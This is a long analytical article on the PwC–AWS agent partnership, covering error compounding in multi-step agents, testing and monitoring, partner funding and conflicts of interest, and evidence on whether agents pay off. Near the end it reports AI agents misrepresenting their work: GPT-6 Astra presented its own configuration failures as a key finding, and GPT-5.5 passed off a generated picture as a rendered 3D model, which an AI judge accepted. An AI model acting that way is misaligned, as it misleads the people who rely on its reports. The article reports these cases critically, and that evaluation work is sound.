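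Approvals also take time. If each of 1,000 complaints a month needs three two-minute approvals, reviewers spend 100 hours a month on them, a large part of one person's job. If the company cuts each approval to 20 seconds to save time, reviewers will probably approve nearly everything and catch few mistakes.

Software can enforce some limits without a reviewer. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reports that governance, monitoring and security were a key focus of the agent strategy that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented at re:Invent. One of the new products, AWS Greenlight, converts a company's written rules into formal logic and checks an agent's action before it takes effect. In CBINEWS's example, a customer talks an agent into a $201 refund, and Greenlight blocks it because the limit is $200. The drug maker could have a rule requiring a safety specialist's signature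 before a complaint involving possible harm is closed. But the check relies on the record being right, so the complaint would pass if the agent failed to record the dizziness as possible harm.

AWS also launched IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity in AWS's permission system. Until now, companies have generally assigned permissions to employees or to fixed programs. With separate identities, the drug maker could let one agent search past complaints and another draft replies, and could see from the log which agent had done what.

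### Errors in a 20-step process

Handling one complaint can easily take 20 steps, counting each lookup, classification and draft. The earlier ten-step calculation assumed that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. On the same assumption, if each of the 20 steps is right 99% of the time, about 82% of complaints (0.99^20) finish without an error. At 95% per step, about 36% do.

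If a check after each step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. Over 20 steps, 98% of complaints (0.999^20) then finish without an error.

| Each step is right | Complaints without error, no checks | With checks that correct nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 82% | 98% |
| 95% of the time | 36% | 90% |

For a company with 1,000 complaints a month, the checks in the first row would reduce the number with errors from about 180 to about 20. A single check at the end that caught and corrected nine in ten of the complaints with errors would leave about as few (18% × 0.1 = 1.8%). But by then the agent might already have given the nurse the wrong advice, so at least some checks have to come before the steps that are hard to reverse.

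Real errors aren't independent. An early mistake often causes later ones. If the agent identifies the wrong batch at step 3, it will search the wrong factory records at step 8 and may draft a wrong explanation at step 15. Some complaints are also harder than others. A badly translated email with no serial number is likely to cause trouble at many steps, while a clear one may cause none.

With this kind of clustering, the share of complaints handled without any error is probably higher than 82%, but each complaint with errors will contain more of them on average. If each of the 20 steps is right in 99% of complaints, the error-free share could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if every error falls in a different complaint, because the 20 steps then affect 1% of complaints each, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1%. The 82% figure is near the bottom of this range because it assumes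 that errors are independent.

Dependence weakens the checks more. If the same model does the work and checks it, it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. If a check catches only half the errors at each step, the figure in the first row of the table drops from 98% to 90%. Human reviewers have a similar problem, because a fluent draft can persuade them before they have gone back to the nurse's words. A check is more useful if it draws on different information, such as shipping records that show whether the company ever sent that batch to the nurse's hospital.

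Errors can also cluster in time. If the factory changes the format of a product's serial numbers, the agent may get every complaint about that product wrong for a week, while the monthly average still looks fine.

### Testing before launch

Testers can run the agent on old complaints whose correct answers specialists have confirmed. They should check the steps as well as the result, because an agent can reach the right conclusion from the wrong batch record. They should also run each complaint several times, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

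Rare cases need the most attention, and an ordinary sample contains too few of them. Suppose the company wants to be reasonably sure that the agent misses fewer than 1% of reports of possible harm. By the rule of thumb used for the invoice pilot, it would have to test the agent on about 300 such reports without a miss. If one complaint in 20 involves possible harm, a random sample would need about 6,000 complaints, and Alnylam's teams handled hundreds. A company of that size would have to collect harm reports from many years or write realistic artificial ones, which would test only the problems the writers thought of.

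Testers should also find out how reliable the system's confidence scores are. Alnylam's system uses a score to check that it has filled in each field of a complaint record correctly. If people will review only the records with low scores, the company needs to know how often the high-scoring ones are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 complaints in a month get a high score and 2% of those contain a serious error. Then 18 faulty complaints would reach the quality system that month without anyone reviewing them.

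The last stage before launch could be a trial in which the agent answers live complaints but staff work as before and don't use its answers. This takes longer and saves no money while it lasts, but it is probably the best protection against a test set that was tidier than real complaints.

### Running and correcting the agent

The group's third job begins after launch. In the cloud-cost system, each request gets a trace ID, a label that links the supervisor's choice of agent, the tools that agent used and the model's responses. Amazon CloudWatch collects performance figures and raises alerts, and AWS CloudTrail records requests to AWS services for later audits. If a complaint were handled incorrectly, engineers could use a similar trace to find out whether the model had misread the nurse's account or a search of the batch records had returned the wrong result.

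Logs like these record what the agent did, but usually not whether it was right. To check that, specialists would have to re-examine a random sample of finished complaints, including ones that the agent handled with high confidence. A 5% sample of 1,000 monthly complaints is 50, which is enough to notice if the agent starts getting a fifth of complaints wrong, but not to detect a rise in its error rate from 1% to 2%.

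When staff correct an answer in PwC's toolkit, the correction goes back to the company's quality system. That fixes the record but doesn't by itself change how the agent handles the next complaint. Someone has to look for patterns in the corrections and change the agent's instructions, tool descriptions or examples. Each correction should also become a new test case, because a change that helps the agent handle one kind of complaint can make it mishandle another.

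The underlying technology will keep changing as well. AWS says it had closed Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, its earlier service for building agents, to new customers by mid-August 2026. Alnylam's choice of Claude dates from a project that began in 2023, several generations of models ago. Under a managed services contract, PwC would presumably repeat the tests after each change, but the client should keep its own copy of the test cases and logs. Without them, the client would struggle to judge how well PwC is running the agent or to hand the job to someone else.

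## Why do a consultancy and a cloud company sell agents together?

AWS earns money when companies use its computing and AI models, but much of the work of putting an agent into a company involves neither. In the complaint example, somebody has to persuade the head of quality to change how the department works, define when a complaint is "closed", and decide which actions need a signature. PwC sells that kind of work, but it doesn't rent out data centres or make the leading AI models. Each firm therefore has something that would be slow and expensive for the other to build.

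### What each firm lacks

*Expanding the BOX Program to Business Consulting and Advisory Partners*, by Lowe, Roma and Cibik, describes an invitation-only AWS programme whose first members include Bain and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). AWS values these firms' ability to "engage directly with C-suite and LOB executives", meaning a company's top managers and the heads of its business lines. This access matters because a technology department can decide by itself to rent more storage, but usually not to have safety specialists stop reading every complaint.

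Taimur Rashid, a managing director in AWS's AI engineering business, gives a similar list in CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*, saying partners bring "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach". AWS also competes with Microsoft and Google for the same clients. CRN cites estimates that AWS had 28% of the cloud infrastructure market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google. A company that builds its agents on one supplier's services probably won't move them soon, so AWS benefits if a friendly consultancy advises the company when it chooses a supplier.

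PwC gets technology to build on, training for its staff, and possibly customers, since AWS's salespeople can introduce it to companies that want agents. PwC could get most of this from another cloud supplier, and AWS, which has more than 130,000 partners of all sizes, could get most of what it needs from another consultancy.

### The money in one invented contract

The contract below is hypothetical, and none of its prices come from PwC or AWS. Suppose the drug maker with 1,000 complaints a month hires PwC for three years. In the first year, PwC redesigns the process, builds the agent and moves the complaint, batch and shipping records to AWS. PwC then runs the system for two years.

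| Payment over three years | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the process | Drug maker | PwC | $300,000 |
| Building the agent and moving the records | Drug maker | PwC | $2,700,000 |
| Running the system for two years | Drug maker | PwC | $2,000,000 |
| AI model use | Drug maker | AWS | $120,000 |
| Other computing and storage | Drug maker | AWS | $1,280,000 |
| Partner funding | AWS | PwC | $240,000 |

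The drug maker pays $6.4 million in all. PwC receives $5.24 million, and AWS has $1.16 million left to cover its own costs and profit.

The figure for AI model use assumes $5 for each of 24,000 complaints, the top of the range estimated earlier, and it is still under 10% of the AWS bill. On these numbers, AWS has more to gain from the old systems that PwC moves to its cloud than from the agent itself. (The proportions could be very different at a bank whose agents check millions of transactions.)

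The partner funding consists of $100,000 towards the redesign and 10% of the drug maker's AWS bill. This is less than 5% of PwC's income from the contract, but it would raise PwC's profit by nearly a third if PwC makes a 15% profit on its fees, or $750,000, and keeps all of AWS's money.

If the system saves the drug maker $3 million in each of the two years it runs, the client is still $400,000 out of pocket after three years, while PwC and AWS have been paid in full. PwC could share this risk by making part of its fee depend on the savings. Srivathsan, Starr and Ladiwala report in *Accelerate customer outcomes with the AWS Business Value Realization motion* that 80% of the customers AWS interviewed for a 2026 study were moving towards contracts of this kind. PwC and AWS haven't said how the Intelligent Cloud Group will charge.

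### How AWS rewards its partners

AWS increasingly judges partners by how much their clients spend on AWS, through a system it calls Partner Revenue Measurement. In one version, the partner tags each AWS resource, such as a database, that it sets up for a client. AWS then adds up what the client spends on the tagged resources each month and credits the partner with that revenue, even if an AWS salesperson closed the deal.

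*Unlock revenue insights in the new Attributed Revenue Dashboard* (Bilovsky, Bornholdt and Xu) says this creates "a direct line between Partner impact and AWS investment". Julia Chen, the AWS vice-president who runs its core partner organisation, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*, that in 2027 AWS's programmes will start, "one by one", using the measure to pay incentives. For individual deals, AWS can use a code to match the incentives a partner requests to the revenue the deal produces, according to its *Revenue Attribution ID*.

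The managed services payments have the clearest link to spending. CRN's *8 Huge New AWS Partner Programs, Incentives And AI Tech* reports that in 2026 AWS began paying partners cash for managing clients' systems, and paying them more if those clients' accounts grow. Chen said that customers with a managed services provider spend 3.4 times as much on the cloud. Part of that gap probably exists because large customers are more likely to hire such a provider, but the gap helps explain why AWS pays. It should also interest clients, since AWS earns more when they spend more.

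Other funds pay for work done before any cloud spending. AWS helps pay for initial AI assessments, which may not lead to a project for the partner that carries them out. The programme that Lowe and colleagues describe also covers process redesign and the changes staff have to make. Some funding depends on more than usage. Srivathsan and colleagues describe funding tied to customer outcomes, plus $50,000 in marketing funds for partners that earn a particular AWS qualification.

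The published funding for AWS partners is small for a firm of PwC's size. PwC was one of 60 launch partners for AWS's qualifications in agentic AI, which came with an extra $25,000 for marketing in 2026, according to AWS (2025). AWS says it has put over $115 million into its wider AI qualification programme since 2024. That would average about $245,000 for each of the roughly 470 partners that hold the qualification. But a strategic collaboration agreement can include its own funding, so these programmes are better evidence of what AWS rewards than of how much PwC receives.

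### Forward-deployed engineers

Forward-deployed engineers work inside a client's organisation. *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (Constantin, 2026) traces the idea to the software company Palantir, which coined the term more than a decade ago. At the drug maker, such an engineer might sit with the complaint specialists, notice that the agent keeps misreading one hospital's abbreviations, and correct its instructions that afternoon. Ideally, the engineer also reports the problem to the supplier's product developers.

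Counts of forward deployed engineers (FDEs) may be too high because the job title has become fashionable. In Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), the firm's chief executive, Ray Wang, complains about "fake FDEs" who are really salespeople or sales engineers.

AWS launched its own unit on 30 June 2026 with a budget of $1 billion. The unit sends teams of five or six engineers to a client for about 45 days and charges fixed prices instead of billing by the hour. Quartz (2026) reports a workforce in the thousands, including people AWS would hire or transfer, but Constellation Research says the unit would start with hundreds.

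The $1 billion budget is less generous than it sounds. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, it would pay for 1,000 engineers for a little over three years, or 3,000 for about 13 months. It also has to cover marketing funds, customer credits and money for partners. AWS presumably expects clients' fees to pay for much of the work.

The unit appears to compete with PwC. Amazon contrasts it with "traditional consulting that assesses, recommends, and treats each deployment as a standalone project". Amazon aims it at regulated industries, as PwC does with the new group. When Channel Dive asked about this, the unit's head, Francessca Vasquez, said AWS was "setting the table" with its partners. She expected most clients to want teams that mix AWS's engineers with a partner's. She could imagine partners leading projects, but said in June, "I don't think we're fully there yet".

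AWS moved towards such projects within months. In October it introduced credentials for partners' engineers, and Ruba Borno told Haranas (2026), in *AWS' $1B FDE Push*, that there was "absolutely more demand than supply". One partner, Intuitive.AI, had placed about 42 engineers in a single month. In late November AWS added a qualification for whole firms. An executive at World Wide Technology, which plans to apply, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, that the qualification would bring funding and AWS-led projects. In *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, Pinapala also describes AWS extending the $1 billion investment to "strategic consulting partners". It isn't clear whether PwC has the new qualification.

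For now, the unit probably brings consultancies more work than it takes from them. A thousand engineers in teams of five could complete about 1,600 projects a year if they had no breaks between clients, and many of those clients would also need help with training and redesign. If demand weakened, AWS could keep the most profitable projects for its own engineers.

The two companies conflict more sharply over what happens when a project ends. Amazon promises to leave clients able to run their systems alone, whereas PwC's new group wants to run them for a fee. Some clients will prefer to pay, but those that AWS has made self-sufficient have much less reason to buy managed services.

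### What rivals have committed

Many other firms have announced something similar, and their headline numbers measure quite different things.

| Arrangement | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| PwC and AWS (November 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Accenture and Google Cloud (September 2026) | 1,000 engineers | Not included in Dina's report |
| KPMG and Anthropic (June 2026) | Claude access for 276,000 staff | Not included in Dina's report |
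| WPP and AWS (2026) | No figure in Alliance News's report | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's Deployment Company | About 150 to begin with | $4 billion |
| Anthropic's Ode | No figure in Forrester's account | $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft's Frontier Company | 6,000 | $2.5 billion |

KPMG, another of the big accounting networks, has the largest number of people in the table but arguably one of the weaker commitments, because employees with access to Claude don't necessarily use it, let alone build agents for clients. The 1,000 engineers of Accenture and Google Cloud are better evidence of commitment, since their job, according to Dina, is to work inside clients' organisations.

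The advertising group WPP has a multi-year strategic collaboration agreement with AWS, the closest arrangement to PwC's. Alliance News' *Amazon Web Services teams with WPP subsidiary on agentic AI use* (2026) quotes the head of the WPP unit involved, who promises to turn AI "from experiments into operating systems" for clients' businesses. PwC makes much the same pitch, so its agreement with AWS doesn't look rare.

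The AI developers have committed more money. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* counts about $9 billion in commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft between early May and mid-July 2026. OpenAI's $4 billion is uncertain because Forrester calls it initial investment, while Quartz calls it the venture's valuation, and a company valued at $4 billion may have far less to spend. The venture began with only about 150 people, who came from an engineering firm that OpenAI bought, according to Tavant (2026), a technology services company with its own interest in this market.

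None of the arrangements seems to tie a consultancy to one supplier. Accenture has a forward-deployed practice with Microsoft as well as its unit with Google Cloud, and OpenAI certifies it as a partner. McKinsey and Capgemini have invested in OpenAI's deployment business, even though it could take work from them. The consultancies seem to be spreading their risk, which is sensible when nobody knows which supplier will do best.

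### Will AI replace consultants?

In June 2026 Accenture's shares had their worst day on record, which Dina attributes to fears that AI would hurt consulting. Consultancies have traditionally charged for their people's time. If a project takes 1,000 hours at $250 an hour, the client pays $250,000. If agents cut the work to 400 hours at the same rate, the client pays $100,000, and the firm needs two and a half times as many projects to earn the same amount.

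Clients can also do the work without a consultancy. Forrester describes how Uber sent 30 of its own engineers to work in its finance, legal and personnel departments for two weeks at a time. The time needed to prepare one type of financial report is said to have fallen from two days to ten minutes. Few companies have engineers like Uber's, but Forrester expects large companies to eventually employ such teams themselves.

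A fall in share price reflects investors' expectations rather than a firm's current sales. PwC is privately owned and has no share price, but its revenue still grew slowly in the year to June. Agents could also plausibly create work for consultancies for some years, because somebody has to redesign the processes and connect the old systems. Forrester argues that only the big service firms can staff thousands of projects at once, but it does not settle whether they can do so without going back to their old way of working.

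PwC's interest in the new group is probably partly defensive, because running agents for clients gives it something to sell if agents take over part of the analysis that its junior consultants used to do. A fee for running an agent also depends less on hours than a fee for writing a report, and it continues as long as the client keeps the contract.

### Can PwC give impartial advice?

The main objection to the arrangement is that PwC advises clients on technology while taking part in a supplier's reward programme. Suppose a PwC engineer on the invented contract finds a design that halves the AWS bill. The drug maker would save $700,000, and PwC would lose $70,000 of partner funding. PwC would also lose money if it advised the drug maker to leave its records where they are, or to use a simple rule instead of an agent.

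PwC may still give good advice, because it wants clients to come back, and a client that discovered it had overpaid might not. PwC's own fees are a much bigger temptation than AWS's money, since $5 million in fees is a strong reason to recommend a large project on any cloud. Consultancies had that conflict of interest long before they sold agents. The AWS funding makes it a little worse, and harder for the client to see.

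PwC's best answer is that it has many other suppliers. In May 2026 it expanded an alliance with Anthropic. TechIntelPro's *PwC and Anthropic Expand Alliance for Enterprise AI Operations* (2026) reports that PwC will train and certify 30,000 US staff under the alliance and has set up a finance group that works with Claude. In October it formed an alliance with the AI company Cohere, starting in Canada. Its US firm has the $400 million agreement with Google Cloud, which Roy reports is for security work. Patrick Pugh, whom Channel Insider interviewed about AWS, also manages PwC's alliance with Microsoft.

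These agreements are good evidence that PwC isn't tied to AWS, but some give clients more choice than others. The Anthropic alliance adds little to a client's choice of cloud, because AWS also sells Claude. Cohere's systems can run on a client's own premises, or with no connection to outside networks, according to WebWire's *Cohere and PwC partner to accelerate secure enterprise AI adoption*. That gives clients with very sensitive data an alternative to AWS.

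A PwC team can still favor one supplier even though the firm works with several. The Intelligent Cloud Group's staff are there to build on AWS, and they probably know its products best. A client would be safer getting a recommendation from another part of PwC, or from a different firm, before going to the group.

flashdba's *Cloud Provider Funding 101* shows that Microsoft and Google Cloud also fund their partners. If PwC can earn similar sums from all three, it has less reason to favour AWS. But it still has a reason to favour the cloud over a cheaper solution that needs no cloud supplier, because no supplier is likely to pay PwC for recommending the cheaper solution.

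Clazar's *AWS PRM Resource Tagging Guide* tells partners to get a client's consent before tagging resources in the client's account, and says the client can remove the tags at any time. Before consenting, the drug maker could ask how much AWS will pay PwC because of the tags, and whether PwC will take that amount off its fee.

The other half of the objection is that clients find it hard to switch suppliers. Forrester warns that leaving costs more as a company's data, workflows and rules accumulate around one supplier's platform. The drug maker could probably move its complaint records and test cases easily, but it would have to rebuild the permissions, memory and monitoring it had set up in AgentCore.

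PwC says that agent OS works across different suppliers' systems, which could make it easier to add a Google or Microsoft agent later. But it wouldn't let an agent built on AgentCore run on another cloud. And since agent OS belongs to PwC, a client that uses it to reduce its dependence on AWS may become more dependent on PwC.

AWS's new qualification for partners could add to that dependence. Chen told Haranas that AWS expects each project a partner leads to produce a reusable harness "that the partner can own permanently", including test frameworks and MCP servers. The drug maker's contract should therefore let it keep using those parts after PwC leaves.

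## Do agents in companies pay off?

Agents clearly save time on some tasks, but there is little good evidence so far that they raise the profits of the companies using them. None of the evidence comes from the Intelligent Cloud Group, and much of it is about AI assistants, which help a person with a task, rather than agents.

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign AI to some workers or firms, because the groups with and without it are then alike in most other ways. Surveys cover far more companies, but they mostly collect managers' impressions. Suppliers' accounts of their own successes are the weakest evidence, because suppliers choose which clients and results to report. Tests on realistic office tasks can be rigorous, but they only measure whether an agent can do the work, not whether using it is profitable.

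### What suppliers claim

The most relevant claims for the group are about the complaint system that PwC sells to drug makers. AWS says it cuts processing time by 80% and saves about 100 full-time posts. AWS also credits it with a 50% reduction in "recurrence", which presumably means that the same fault comes back half as often. AWS doesn't name a client, give the number of complaints or say who measured the results. The figures could come from one company, or from the best result at each of several.

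The savings depend heavily on the number of complaints. Suppose an employee works 1,600 hours a year, a complaint used to take four hours of staff time, and the system saves 80% of that. The client would need to handle 50,000 complaints a year to save the work of 100 employees. That is plausible for a very large drug maker, but a company with 1,000 complaints a month would save the work of about 24 employees on the same assumptions.

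PwC is a little more careful than AWS about the 80%. It says a cut of that size is possible but doesn't report that a client achieved it. It also says the system typically lets a team process four times as many complaints, which would mean 75% less time per complaint. The two figures roughly agree, though they may come from the same project.

The recurrence figure is the only one that concerns quality, and its baseline is missing too. PwC says recurrence can be as high as 20% when companies misidentify root causes. Halving a 20% rate would prevent ten recurrences per hundred problems, while halving a 2% rate would prevent one. Neither firm reports how often the system misses possible harm to a patient, which is the error a drug maker should worry about most. It also isn't clear whether the projected 40% cost saving accounts for what the client pays PwC and AWS.

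The claims about Alnylam are somewhat better evidence because they name the company. AWS says Alnylam's staff now find information in 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes. This is a 97% cut, but if staff do one such search for each of 500 complaints, it saves about 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's work.

PwC's Japanese consulting firm makes a similar claim about software development. クラウド Watch's *PwCコンサルティング、開発ライフサイクル全体に生成AIを組み込む「AI駆動開発の本格実装・定着化を支援するサービス」を提供* (2026) reports that the firm confirmed cuts of up to 70% in staff hours across requirements, design, development and testing. That figure is the best result rather than the typical one. If a project saved 70% on testing, which took a fifth of its hours, and 10% on everything else, it would save 22% overall. PwC published the figure while launching a service based on this work, and the article gives no cost, comparison group or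 count of defects in the finished software.

### What managers report

PwC sells AI projects, but 56% of the chief executives in its own survey had seen no significant financial benefit from AI. Another 33% said AI had either cut costs or raised revenue, and only 12% said it had done both. These figures come from PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), which draws on answers from 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, weighted by the size of each country's economy. TechSpot adds that 22% said their costs had risen. In the UK, one of the group's starting countries, 74% reported little or no change in revenue from AI and 60% reported little or no change in costs, according to PwC's *29th CEO Survey*.

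*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that also sells AI projects. In the survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, a share that was also unchanged.

The survey of senior executives by Yotzov and colleagues is probably the most trustworthy of the three. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes it as representative. Research teams at four institutions that don't sell AI ran it: the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University.

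| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives, 95 countries | September–November 2025 | 12% report lower costs and higher revenue, 56% neither |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | May–June 2026 | 37% report any effect on operating profit |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives, four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | About 90% report no effect on productivity over three years |

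None of these surveys can show what would have happened without AI. A bank whose costs fell by 3% in the year it introduced agents may also have closed some branches that year, and its chief executive can only guess how much of the saving came from the agents. An executive who championed them will probably overestimate it. But executives can also miss a real productivity gain of 1% among ordinary business fluctuations, so some who answered "no effect" may have had a small one.

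The surveys also mix agents with chatbots and everything else that companies call AI. In PwC's figure for agents alone, from a May 2025 survey, two-thirds of early adopters reported measurable productivity gains. But early adopters tend to be the companies that expect to benefit, and the survey is now a year and a half old.

In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. They could all be right even though the profit figures are weak. If AI saves each employee an hour a week, the company still pays the same wages, so its profit rises only if employees use that hour for something that earns or saves money.

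### Experiments in real companies

The most informative study of an agent in a large company comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that took on standard requests, and answered the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 worked without the agent. The dataset contains 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started.

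The agent made the average chat 3.2% shorter, or about 15 seconds out of nearly eight minutes. There was no clear change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back within a week about the same problem.

The overall effect is small largely because only 5.8% of chats were of a kind the agent could take. Those became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, a big drop when the average rating was 3.57. Chats that the agent took no part in also became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose slightly, because workers had more attention for them and switched away from them less often. These chats made up 94% of the total, so by a rough calculation they account for more than half of the time saved.

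Wang and colleagues also compared 11,069 chats that the agent began with similar ones that people handled alone:

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| A worker, after software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
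| A worker, after software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| A worker who stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |

The agent saved a lot of time when it succeeded and wasted some when it failed, which happened about two times in three. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result because the chats that went wrong weren't chosen at random. Customers who become frustrated with an agent may have harder problems, or less patience, than the customers in the matching chats.

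If Alibaba's agent finished 35% of the 5.8% of chats it could take, it handled about one chat in 50 without help. But chat length doesn't measure the work involved, because these workers usually had about three chats open at once. A chat the agent finished alone may have taken hardly any of a worker's time, in which case the 3.2% understates the labour saved. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so it presumably thought the agent worthwhile, although it can't have had time for a full analysis.

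AI models have improved a lot since August 2024, and an agent built today would probably finish far more than 35% of these chats. The drop in ratings might be harder to fix. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone came back no more often than others, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated.

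Other experiments tested AI that assists people instead of acting for them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another study of Alibaba's customer service, found that an assistant made workers faster but lowered the quality of the best workers' service. Customers gave these workers lower ratings and had to come back more often. The evidence suggests that the assistant disrupted these workers' usual way of working. An average across all staff would hide this, so a company that tests an agent should look at its best workers' results separately.

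*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product development problems. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. The result is impressive, but a company still has to do a lot to turn good product ideas into higher sales.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the study closest to PwC's own line of work, covered consultants, data analysts and managers. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it was very good. AI raised the average quality of their work by 18%. It also raised their earnings by $0.83 a minute on ordinary tasks, but by only $0.18 on "agentic" tasks, which involve several steps and tools. The smaller gain could be due to chance. People did the work with a model's help, so the study didn't test agents themselves, but it suggests that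 results from short writing and analysis tasks are a poor guide to longer processes like complaint handling.

### Can agents do office work at all?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as building a web app, drawing a floor plan or analysing data. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent passes if a paying client would find its work at least as good.

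The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier. Newer models have appeared since July, so the best agents can probably do better now.

At a 15.8% success rate, hiring the professional would often still be cheaper. The average project was worth about $580, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full $150 every time, each success would cost about $950, including the money spent on failures. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than $150. At $150 an attempt, the agent would have to succeed on more than about 26% of projects to be cheaper than the professionals, and someone would still have to check which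 work was acceptable.

That sorting is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human judges' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5's 3D model of a bathroom was crude and unfinished, and it had made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A judge would notice only by opening the model file. PwC and AWS's clients could have the same trouble if they rely on one agent to check another.

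Freelance design work is quite different from settling invoices. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on work closer to an ordinary office job, using tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

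Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the agents' outputs if an employee had handed it in, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the agents completed 65% of the tasks. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have believed that finding.

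But agents can pass this threshold suddenly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. An agent that is nearly good enough may save a company little work, because a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, while a slightly better one may save most of the work.

Both tests probably understate what a well-built agent can do in one narrow process. The invoice agent would handle thousands of similar cases using instructions that engineers had refined for months, while each freelance project is new. But the tests also leave out some difficulties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Handling a complaint often requires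 finding out details that no test of this kind would include, such as that one distributor puts the batch number in the wrong box.

### Why have returns been weak?

**The models weren't good enough.** This is clearly part of the answer. Most of the survey evidence covers years when agents failed at nearly everything in the Remote Labor Index, and even the 15.8% is low. It probably isn't the whole answer. Between the McKinsey surveys of 2025 and 2026 the models improved a great deal, and the share of large organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one function rose from 27% to 40%. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed the same. (It may simply be too early for the newest agents to have had an effect.)

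**The data is poor.** This explanation is plausible, but AWS has a reason to favour it, since it has just launched AWS Context to fix the problem. The evidence is also mostly correlational. PwC found that chief executives whose companies had strong "foundations" for AI, including technology that connects the whole enterprise, were three times as likely to report meaningful returns. Such companies are probably better run in other ways too, which could also explain the returns.

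PwC goes further on the page where it sells its AWS services, saying that the top 20% of companies get 74% of the financial returns from AI and that "Cloud is what separates them." The first claim could well be true, but it doesn't support the second, because successful companies may also have better managers, more money or easier processes to automate.

**Costs reduce the gains.** About one in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. According to PPC Land, the research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. Other costs matter too. In the invented contract described earlier, PwC's fees were far larger than the bill for AI models, and a project like that can lose money even if the agent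 works well.

**The effects take years.** Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, after almost no effect in the past three. There is some precedent for a delay. In US Census data from 2017 and 2021, manufacturers that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, and those that survived later grew faster. Older companies suffered more than young ones, which is a bad sign for PwC's typical clients.

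Companies may also choose to delay the profits. Paul Griggs, PwC's US chief executive, says in The News International's *2 biggest misconceptions about AI, says PwC CEO* (2026) that taking the savings from AI as profit, instead of investing them in growth, is "the lazy way". A company that reinvested its savings would show little return for a while, even if its agents worked well. But this explanation can be used to excuse almost any result. A client should agree at the start how long it will wait, or it may keep paying for a failed project.

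### The case for redesigning the work

PwC prefers a different explanation, that companies add AI to processes they haven't changed. Griggs calls AI adoption "a change-management exercise" and warns that AI will only complicate a badly run business. In July, he said companies keep mistakenly treating AI purely as a technology upgrade. In November, his colleague Tyson Cornell said that "clients aren't approaching AI as a technology upgrade", Dina reports. Both could be right if PwC's clients are ahead of other companies, but the new group is needed more if Griggs is right.

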